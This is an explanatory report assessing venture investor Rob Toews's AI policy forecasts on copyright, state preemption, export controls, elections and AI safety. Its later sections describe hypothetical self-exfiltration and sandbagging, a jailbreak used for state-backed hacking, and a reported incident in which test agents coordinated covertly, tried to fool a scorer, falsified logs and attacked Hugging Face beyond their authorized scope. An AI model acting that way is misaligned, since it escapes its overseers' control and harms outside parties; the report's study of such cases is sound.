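# Rob Toews on AI regulation and government policy

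## Who Rob Toews is and how to read his policy writing

Rob Toews is a partner at Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm that invests in artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and writes a regular column on AI for the business magazine Forbes. Some of his writing concerns government, including what rules the United States should have for AI, how courts will treat the companies that train AI models, whether limits on chip sales to China will work, and how AI will figure in elections. At the end of each year, he publishes ten predictions for the next year and marks each of the previous ten right or wrong, which policy commentators seldom do.

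Toews began his career at the consultancy Bain & Company. According to Radical Ventures' *Rob Toews*, the firm's profile of him, he then worked on autonomous-vehicle policy as a White House staffer under President Obama, and later helped lead the strategy team at Zoox, a self-driving car startup that Amazon later bought for $1.3 billion. He became an investor at Highland Capital Partners, where he ran the firm's AI work. The Logic's *Radical Ventures expands to San Francisco with new partner* reported that Radical then hired him as its first partner in the San Francisco Bay Area. He now leads the office there. TEDAI's *Rob Toews*, a speaker's biography from an AI conference, gives the same history and adds that he studied at Stanford before earning law and business degrees at Harvard. He therefore has direct experience of federal policymaking, though only on autonomous vehicles, and has since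 worked for and invested in companies that federal policy governs.

### Ten predictions, then ten grades

The yearly lists are mostly about companies and technology, with one or two of the ten entries about governments or courts. Each entry states flatly what will happen, followed by a few paragraphs of argument. A year later, Toews marks it "Right" or "Wrong" and usually says why. Toews (2024), in *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?*, gave himself six out of ten. Toews (2025), in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, gave himself five, and said he does the exercise "to keep ourselves honest".

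Toews can be strict in grading his own predictions. One for 2025 was that robotaxis would take a double-digit share of the ride-hailing market in at least five large American cities. By that October Waymo, the Google sister company that runs most robotaxis, had 24 percent in San Francisco, 16 in Phoenix, 13 in Los Angeles, 8 in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. Toews marked the prediction wrong, since only three cities had met its numerical threshold and that left no room for a lenient grade.

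Other predictions are loosely worded. Toews forecast "major progress" on AI systems that build better AI systems by themselves, and he marked that prediction right while noting that nobody had yet got the idea to work. As evidence, he cited papers written by a few startups' systems and accepted by academic conferences, OpenAI's announced plan to build an automated researcher, and investors' funding of new companies in the area. He also marked right his prediction that Donald Trump and Elon Musk would fall out, with "meaningful consequences" for AI. The quarrel was public, but Toews conceded that he was speculating about the consequences, since nobody knows what would have happened had the two stayed friends. Four of the five predictions he marked right for 2025 depend on a loose term ("major", "meaningful", "serious" or "begin").

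None of this shows that he cheats, and marking five predictions out of ten wrong is not lenient grading. But it does mean that the totals carry little information. Forecasters who want to know how good they are attach a probability to each prediction. A common way to mark them is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and answering "50 percent" to everything scores 0.25. Toews gives no probabilities. If his "will" meant 90 percent, eleven hits out of twenty over the two years would score 0.37, which is worse than always answering 50 percent. He surely does not mean 90 percent, though, because some of the predictions look like deliberate long shots. He recalls that readers derided the one about data centers in space, which he later marked right. Eleven out of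 twenty would be excellent for long shots and poor for safe bets, and readers cannot tell from the lists which predictions are which.

It is better to compare a policy prediction's wording with what happened, and to treat Toews's grade as his opinion of how well they match. *10 AI Predictions For 2026* opened with the claim that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, would sell shares to the public in 2026 and that OpenAI would not. That is easy to check, because by 31 December it will be clear whether each company has sold shares to the public. Predictions about governments are rarely as easy to check, because a government can start an inquiry, publish guidance or issue an order that courts then block, and a forecaster can count any of these as action.

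### What he expects and what he wants

Toews's policy writing contains both forecasts, which say what he expects governments, courts or companies to do, and recommendations, which say what he thinks governments should do. The two need different tests. Events can show that a forecast was wrong, but they can't directly show that a recommendation was, because a government may ignore good advice, or take bad advice and get lucky.

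In his 2026 column *5 More AI Predictions For The Year 2030*, Toews forecasts that by the end of the decade people will argue in courtrooms and on the campaign trail over whether AI systems deserve legal rights and protections. He does not expect such rights to have unanimous support or to be widely in force by then. He leaves open whether AI systems should have them, so a reader who concludes from this column that he favors rights for AI has mistaken a forecast for a recommendation.

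Toews's plainest recommendation on record comes from an older column, "Here Is How The United States Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence", which Forbes published on 28 June 2020. Neither the column nor his retrospective on the predictions for 2021 was consulted for this report, so this account of the column relies on a single sentence in *Would Regulation Prevent AI From Becoming an Evil Overlord?* by Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist at North Dakota State University. Straub reports that Toews (whose name he spells "Towes") called for a new federal agency to regulate AI, and he puts this next to proposals that he regards as extreme.

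Straub opposes new AI rules, and a proposal like Toews's has to answer his arguments. He argues that existing law already covers most of the harm that AI can do. A drone has to obey aviation rules whoever or whatever flies it, a self-driving car has to obey traffic law, and a company whose robot injures someone can face a civil suit. Legislators can fill any gaps as they appear. He also argues that new rules would fall hardest on small firms, since large ones have the staff to deal with regulators, and would not stop anybody abroad. Straub does see work for existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and he would like Congress to stop states from writing their own AI laws. He does not say what powers Toews wanted the agency to have, so his objections are to regulation in general. They are much stronger against an agency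 that licenses every AI product than against one that only gathers information or advises existing regulators.

Some of Toews's writing falls between the two kinds. In his predictions for 2026, he praises the logic of the Biden administration's controls on chip sales to China but says the controls will probably backfire. He is judging a policy there, but in the excerpts Radical published, he doesn't say what the government should do instead.

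### His financial interest

Toews makes his living from the success of AI companies. Radical invests in little else. In September 2026 it announced the largest venture capital fund in Canadian history (Radical Ventures, 2026). The fund has raised US$1 billion so far, with Canadian pension funds and banks among the backers (Nichols, 2026). Radical plans to back twelve companies that could each reach a value of a trillion dollars, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026). Toews has led its investments in companies including Reka, which trains its own AI models, and Twelve Labs, which makes software for searching and understanding video. Government decisions on chips, copyright, liability and mergers all affect what such companies are worth.

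Radical, where Toews is a partner, has also invested in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models. Cohere appears in his columns, most clearly in his predictions for 2022. In the excerpts that Radical Ventures (2021) published, he predicts that Cohere, then valued at $200 million, will pass a billion dollars within the year. He also predicts that Toronto, where Radical itself is based, will become the most important center for AI outside Silicon Valley and China, and names Cohere as part of the reason. An editor's note discloses Radical's stake in ClimateAi, a company in a field that another prediction covers, but the excerpts have no such note about Cohere. The Forbes version may have carried its own disclosure. A year later, Toews graded his own predictions, and the firm's newsletter, Radical Ventures' *Radical Reads* (2022), listed the rise of Toronto among his "significant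 hits".

The interest can also extend to the evidence Toews cites when he grades his own predictions. When he marked himself right about scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI models as they get more data and computing power) spreading to biology, one of his examples was work by Nabla Bio, a protein-design startup. Radical's own newsletter lists Nabla Bio as one of the firm's investments. The example may be sound, but a reader would want to know about the investment.

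This doesn't show that Toews simply writes what suits his portfolio. He predicted that in 2024 an American court would find that training AI models on internet data violates copyright, which would have been bad for Reka and most of the industry. And if Straub is right that regulation hurts startups more than large companies, the federal AI agency Toews wants could cost him money as a venture investor. He could still have a selfish motive for wanting one, since rules that reassure customers may enlarge the market, but if self-interest can be made to fit any opinion, it doesn't explain why he holds the ones he does.

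His financial interest probably does affect his choice of subjects and his general tone. His lists focus on new markets and companies about to break through, and they treat government mainly as an outside force acting on the industry. People who lose a job or are denied a loan because of an AI system appear less often. This matters little for his forecasts, because they can be checked against what happens, whatever he stood to gain. His recommendations can't be checked that way, so it is fair to ask who would profit from them.

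### The record before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people began writing about AI policy soon after. Toews's earlier writing is of interest because fewer people were paying attention to the subject then. Besides the column on regulation, he wrote "Deepfakes Are Going To Wreak Havoc On Society. We Are Not Prepared", dated 25 May 2020, whose headline is both a forecast and a complaint about policy. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), a paper on faked video in the campaign, cites that column.

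Radical Ventures, Toews's employer, credits him with "foreseeing AI’s jump to the forefront of Washington’s policy agenda" in his predictions for 2021, and calls this one of the year's significant wins. Radical is summarizing Toews's own grading and doesn't give the wording of the prediction, so it is hard to tell how much he had risked. Washington was certainly starting to address AI. In April 2021 the FTC published guidance that, as Straub describes it, reminded developers and users of AI that the existing rules on accuracy, deception and discrimination applied to them too. But the forecast was modest, at least as Radical reports it, because it covered only whether AI would get attention, not whether Congress would pass anything or which way a law would lean.

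The list for 2022 had two entries that bear on policy. Toews predicted that collaboration and investment between American and Chinese actors in AI would all but cease. He also predicted that "responsible AI", the usual name for efforts to make AI systems fair, explainable and safe to use, would begin to change from a vague phrase into a set of routine practices inside companies. He thought that people who build AI had become more aware of the problems but found the subject too abstract to work into their daily work, and that 2022 would bring practices and toolkits they could use.

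That diagnosis assumes that abstraction is the obstacle and that companies will fix the problem on their own once somebody sells them a better tool. Suppose a bank buys software to test its lending model for bias. The software makes it easy to find out that the model turns down too many applicants from one neighborhood, but fixing the model may still mean fewer profitable loans, and nothing in the toolkit makes the bank accept that loss. The bank might accept it out of decency or fear of a scandal or lawsuit, or it might file the report and do nothing. A regulator changes this calculation by penalizing inaction, but the forecast, as Radical excerpted it, doesn't mention one.

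Self-government also assumes that firms will find their own faults. Even Straub gives a counterexample, taken from the FTC's guidance, in which outside researchers used data from an academic hospital to discover a flaw in a health-care AI system that neither the developer nor the users had found. Straub treats this as a lesson about transparency, but it is at least as good an argument for letting outsiders examine a company's systems.

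Toews did not claim that company practice would be enough. He said that it would begin to become routine, and a person can expect firms to act first and still want a federal agency to act as well. He was also right that there would be a market. Signal 1, a startup that one of Radical's partners co-founded and that Radical has invested in, now sells hospitals tools to govern and monitor their AI systems, according to the newsletter that carried Toews's predictions for 2030. Responsible AI is a more direct business opportunity for an investor when it is a product than when it is a legal duty. Radical's summary of his retrospective on 2022 lists language AI and Toronto among the hits but does not mention this prediction, which the word "begin" made hard to get wrong.

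His next list, for 2023, came out during the first excitement over ChatGPT. It included predictions about the release of GPT-4, humanoid robots and the future of web search, but none about AI regulation. The prediction most related to government was that companies would commit many billions of dollars to chip factories in the United States as the country made contingency plans for Taiwan.

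## Regulators, courts and the contest between federal and state law

Two of Toews's predictions for 2024 concerned the law. He expected the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the accounts of American public companies, to challenge the way cloud companies were investing in AI startups. He also expected a US court to find that training generative AI on internet data breaches copyright. He pointed out in the excerpts in Radical Ventures' *10 AI Predictions for 2024* (2023) that either event could cost the industry a lot of money.

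### A $100 million round trip

The practice Toews had in mind is called round-tripping. In his example, a cloud company invests $100 million in an AI startup, which guarantees to spend the money on the cloud company's services. The table shows the cloud company's books, assuming it starts with $100 million in cash and ignoring for now the cost of running the computers.

| Step | Cash | Shares in the startup | Reported revenue |
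|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | $100 million | none | none |
| The cloud company buys shares in the startup | none | $100 million | none |
| The startup spends the money on cloud services | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The company has its cash back and can report $100 million of sales to its shareholders. Toews objects that this is not arm's-length revenue, since the buyer paid with the seller's own money.

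The startup does get real computing, though, and the cloud company real shares, so whether the accounts mislead depends on what the shares are worth. If running the computers costs $60 million, the cloud company reports a profit of $40 million. If the shares are worth the full $100 million, that profit is genuine, and the company has in effect sold computing for shares. If they are worth only $50 million, it has lost $10 million, but the loss will appear only when it writes the shares down, perhaps years later. American accounting rules address this by requiring a seller to deduct from revenue whatever it pays a customer, unless it gets something distinct and of equal value in return. Shares in a young AI company are hard to value, so it is easy to dispute whether they are worth what the seller paid.

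Toews marked this forecast right, which was generous. Radical printed the grade without his reasons. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their investments and partnerships. A year later its staff reported that some of the deals required the startups to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud, which is round-tripping. So a regulator did look into the practice, but its concern was competition. Toews had mentioned accounting in his headline and named the SEC in his text, and the SEC announced no such case in 2024.

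He also said that the number and size of the deals would "drop dramatically", but they didn't. In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic and became Anthropic's main cloud and training partner. By January 2026 critics were complaining about a wider circle of deals that included chipmakers. In *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026* (Branch and Beller, 2026), Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen blamed "circular funding tie-ups" for feeding an AI bubble.

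### Copyright

The copyright forecast depended on fair use, a doctrine that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. Judges decide case by case, and Congress has told them to weigh the purpose of the copying (including whether it is commercial and whether it produces something new), the nature of the original, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. In AI training, these factors conflict. Developers copy whole works for profit, which weakens a fair use defense, but it helps them that their models usually produce something quite different from any single book or picture in the training data. The effect on the market is the hardest to judge, because a model's novel may take sales from human novelists without repeating a line of their work.

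Toews acknowledged that there were no clear answers yet, but still predicted how at least one court would rule. The prediction was less rash than it sounds, because many suits were before different judges and a single adverse ruling would have been enough. At the end of 2024, he counted nearly three dozen suits. No court had issued a meaningful ruling in any of them, so he marked the forecast wrong and said he had been too optimistic about how quickly American courts move. He expected that the first or second quarter of 2025 should show much more clearly where they were heading.

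He was right about that. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used legal summaries from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service to train its search tool. Toews had named this case as one to watch. The ruling came too late for his forecast, and would not have satisfied it anyway because Ross's tool was not generative. Two federal judges in California ruled on generative models that June. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

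Toews was wrong about more than the speed of the courts. The first two judges to decide the question for generative models ruled for the developers. His broader warning about liability has proved more accurate, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. David Atkinson of Georgetown University, another of the experts Branch and Beller asked, expected at least one more payout in the billions during 2026.

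### Musk's break with Trump

Toews predicted that Trump and Musk would fall out in 2025. In the excerpt that Radical Ventures (2024) published, he wrote that the break would disappoint people who worry about AI safety, because it would "all but ensure" a hands-off approach from the government. A year later, he argued that this had happened. He wrote that Musk favors strong safety regulation, including by the states, and had supported a California bill called SB 1047. In Musk's absence, Toews wrote, the administration had taken an "entirely hands-off stance toward AI regulation of any kind".

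SB 1047 was a 2024 bill aimed at the largest AI models, those that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violations caused serious harm. Much of the industry opposed the bill. Musk backed it in August 2024, although it could have applied to his AI company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

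Musk's support for the bill is good evidence of what he thought in 2024, but much weaker evidence of what the White House would have done had he stayed. Toews admits he is speculating but still thinks it "safe to assume" that the break had a meaningful effect.

The timing weakens Toews's argument. By his own account, the relationship between Musk and Trump began to sour in May 2025 and collapsed on 5 June. Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, on his first day in office in January, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Three days later he signed another order to remove "barriers" to American leadership in AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all their AI laws. If Musk was arguing for safety rules in those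 months, he was not succeeding, even though he still had influence with Trump.

In October 2023, Biden issued the order that Trump later revoked. Biden's stated reason was that AI held potential for both "promise and peril" (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In his posts on Radical's site, Toews does not comment on the order or on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. His opinion of either cannot be inferred from his opinion of Biden's chip controls.

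Musk's conduct since the break also casts doubt on his support for state regulation. xAI has gone to court against AI laws in Colorado, California and Minnesota that deal with discrimination, the disclosure of training data and fake nude images. A person can oppose all three and still want rules against catastrophes. But Toews wrote of "robust AI safety regulation, including at the state level", and a White House with Musk in it might well have fought many of the same state laws.

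### What Trump ordered in December 2025

As proof of how far the administration had gone, Toews wrote that Trump had just issued an order that "bans states from implementing any AI regulations at all". He was referring to Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of the order, consists of instructions to federal officials and contains no such ban.

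Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and told the department to deny states with laws on the list some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. He also told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

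He also asked two regulators to look for ways to override state laws using their existing powers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state ones. The FTC was to make the more inventive argument that a state requiring a company to alter a model's truthful answers may be requiring it to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. Two White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws but leave alone lawful state rules on child safety, the state's own use of AI, and some other matters.

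An executive order could not have done what Toews describes anyway. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but federal law here means the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that agencies make under powers Congress has given them. A president's instructions to officials do not override a state law unless they rest on one of these. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, told Branch and Beller in January 2026 that the order "does not, on its own, override state laws". Trump's order reflects this limit, since it calls for a national standard from Congress and describes its other measures as a stopgap.

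Congress could pass a real ban on state AI regulation, and some of its members have tried. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* recounts that supporters of the House's 2025 bill cut the proposed freeze from ten years to five and tied it to broadband money before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again that November through the annual defense bill. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a narrower draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. For three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models, and in exchange large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

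A kinder reading of Toews is that he expected the order to stop the states in practice, and Colorado offers the best support for that reading. The state's law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that unfairly disfavor people in protected groups, was the only one Trump singled out in the order. xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department joined the suit later that month, arguing that the law compelled discrimination and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A department official accused Colorado of forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion), in a statement quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

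Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May the state repealed it. Federal pressure may have hurried the repeal, but efforts to amend and delay the law were already under way when the Justice Department intervened, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. The administration kept attacking the repealed law, citing it in July in a new proposal against state AI rules, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

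Minnesota's experience is harder to reconcile with any kind of ban. Months after Trump's order, the state passed a law against AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nudes, with a penalty of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, arguing that it violated the right to free speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI has appealed. Another federal court refused xAI's request to block California's law on disclosing training data, and that dispute is also on appeal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Neither refusal is a final ruling on whether the laws are constitutional, but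 xAI would hardly have needed to make a free-speech argument against a state AI law if Trump had already banned such laws.

### "Entirely hands-off" in 2026

Toews's description of the administration as "entirely hands-off" was out of date within six months. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the government a role in checking the most advanced models before their release. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly put off a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing event.

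The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out the procedure. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government can choose together. Participation is voluntary, and Trump expressly stated that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. A commentary in Just Security points out that he could not have created a licensing system by executive order without a statute to rely on. The same limit applied to his order against state laws.

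Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration acted under a statute, sending Anthropic an export control directive that barred every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public but had limited Mythos 5, a more powerful version, to a small group of users because of fears about hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, so it switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict the most advanced models.

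The two sides disagreed about whether there was any danger. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details, but that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen the method find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

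It is also doubtful that export law allowed the directive. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's country. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, this fits chatbots poorly, because a user has only potential access to answers that do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access does not count. The department could in principle have used a formal control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created one. The hands-off policy had left the administration with weaker tools when it decided to intervene.

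OpenAI came under pressure next, and on 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts. OpenAI said that this should not become the long-term default. On the same day, a writer in the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary program had turned out to be an involuntary licensing system. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also dismissed the word "voluntary".

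Toews could answer that none of this is regulation in the ordinary sense, because no statute or published rule specifies in advance what a developer must do. Axios' *AI+ Government* made a similar distinction that June, describing a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. That would support part of his claim, since Trump still opposed general rules for AI. But "entirely hands-off" would still be inaccurate, because the government had kept one company's best models off the market for 18 days and influenced who could use another's.

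The events of June also weaken Toews's explanation of the policy. He had treated Musk's presence as the main influence that might have moved Trump toward AI safety, and thought Musk's departure nearly guaranteed that Trump would not take it up. The hacking ability of the new models seems to have moved the administration instead. Officials feared that people would misuse the models. Toews uses the term "AI safety incident" for a different danger, in which a system acts on its own goals against its users' intentions.

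## AI safety incidents, jobs and the politics of AI

The last of Toews's predictions for 2025 was that "the first real AI safety incident" would occur that year. He uses the term for AI systems escaping human control. He treats people's misuse of systems they control as a separate problem, along with the ways AI makes surveillance easier and perpetuates bias.

Toews expected the first AI safety incident to be small. In the excerpt that Radical Ventures published, he ruled out killer robots and thought most likely nobody would get hurt. He suggested that a model might secretly copy itself to another server for self-preservation, or try to escape stricter scrutiny by deliberately doing badly in tests of its abilities. He expected people to catch the model before it did any real harm, but thought the incident would still be an "eye-opening moment" for the AI community and society at large.

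A year later, Toews marked the prediction wrong. The closest case was a hacking campaign that Anthropic had recently disclosed, in which a group backed by the Chinese state got around Claude's safeguards and had it break into chosen organizations largely by itself. Toews could easily have counted this as a sixth correct prediction, but he did not, because the hackers had set the goals and directed the main steps, and Claude had done what its users wanted. The distinction also matters for policy, because a government can try to deter hackers by prosecuting them, but that does nothing about a model that acts against its users' wishes.

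Toews added that a true incident "will happen eventually". It took about six months.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It set tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

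*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the agents' motives from about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Toews had excluded the Claude campaign because people were directing it. In the later attack on Hugging Face, the agents chose the target themselves, without human direction. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but only the practice targets it had assigned, and one agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorized "only" the target server.

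Whether the agents were pursuing their own goals is harder to say. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a shortcut to the answers but believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results in detail. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 that was the main motive. Roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

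Toews wrote in 2024 of a model hiding its abilities to advance "whatever goals it has been given", so the incidents he imagined included ones in which an AI pursued a goal set by people. By that description, the agents' behavior shouldn't be excluded just because OpenAI had told them to pass a test. A year later he used a stricter description, a system "formulating and acting on its own goals". Some of the agents arguably met that one too, because they risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others, which nobody had asked them to do.

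The agents' behavior clearly conflicted with their users' intentions, and many of the agents recognized this. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another refused to join because the activity was malicious. Few agents refused, and more than 90 percent of those already established on the message board when the attack began took part. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

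Agents deceived humans less than Toews's examples might suggest. They planted false entries about their own actions in at least 96 of the records, but these were small trials of a method meant to fool the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people, such as labeling malicious files sent to Hugging Face as routine tests. But Toews offered deception as one form an incident might take, not as a requirement.

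Toews was wrong that people would stop the first incident before it did real harm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI's security team did not realize what was happening until 19 July, by which time agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn why this mattered.

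OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot". Fortune (2026) called it a "rogue AI incident", much as Toews had written of a system "truly going rogue". One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning before something worse.

The agents were working in an unusual setting with reduced safeguards, and 93 percent of the exercises they discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact what they published. They did not study how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The case still fits Toews's definition. He was right to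 mark his forecast for 2025 wrong, and the event he described later took place in a year for which his published list had no such prediction.

### Talk of AGI

In that list, Toews instead predicted that people would talk less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board, and about superintelligence, which would far exceed them. He thought a consensus was forming that superintelligence was probably not close and might not matter much, since existing AI was already valuable enough to reshape every industry. He expected the heads of the large AI companies to spend more time on business customers, and commentators to turn to subjects such as jobs and China.

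Toews had made a related forecast in 2024, in *5 AI Predictions For The Year 2030*. He argued that people would stop using the term "AGI" by the end of the decade because the concept is not very coherent. If an AI could explain all of human biology but was still worse than people at other things, he asked, who would care whether it was "general"? Someone who accepts this argument can still worry a great deal about superintelligence, so that worry could outlast the term.

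Neither did in 2026. Toews gave no measure of how common such talk had been, but even the Radical newsletter that carried his newer forecasts for 2030 featured *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by researchers at DeepMind and three universities on how AI might move from general intelligence to superintelligence. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it was also harder to treat loss of control as a subject for cocktail parties.

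### The midterm elections

Toews predicted in a headline that AI would be "one of the central issues" in the November 2026 congressional elections. He went further in the text, writing that AI would dominate them.

Toews wrote that graduates were struggling to find work because AI could do entry-level tasks, and that companies had laid off tens of thousands of people in 2025 as a direct result of AI. He argued that no American politician wants to take an unpopular position on job losses, so Trump, who has a populist streak, would feel growing pressure to defend workers against AI. That would complicate his party's support for the technology. In Toews's view, Democrats would find it natural to call for limits on AI, but they would have to avoid seeming hostile to growth or careless about competition with China. They would also have to reconcile their climate goals with pressure to generate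 more power for AI, some of it from natural gas.

Voters ranked AI much lower. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said only 1 percent named it as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). NBC's exit poll found voters cared most about the economy (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

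The 1 percent probably understates AI's influence. Someone who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill, or fears losing a job to a chatbot, may well tell a pollster that the most important issue is "the economy". Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centers among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. But AI is still far from dominating an election.

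Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, provoked much stronger feelings. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests about them. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of such projects. CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), this anger helped shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress, while political groups funded by supporters of AI struggled to win races despite their money. One such network, Leading the Future, had started with about $100 million in backing.

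Toews foresaw that AI would be politically awkward but was mostly wrong about the reason. He mentioned energy only in describing Democrats as torn between the climate and the need for more power, which assumed that the data centers would be built. Many voters did not want them built. They complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and people in Buchanan's focus groups described "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

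Democrats did face a balancing act, though more over construction than jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, warned against reading the local votes as a national mandate, because some places want the investment. He also pointed to Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who grew more skeptical of data centers before losing his election. Abbott's shift gives some support to the idea that public anger would strain the party's enthusiasm for AI. Trump's most forceful intervention in the industry that year, the export controls on Anthropic's models, was a response to fears about hacking, not jobs.

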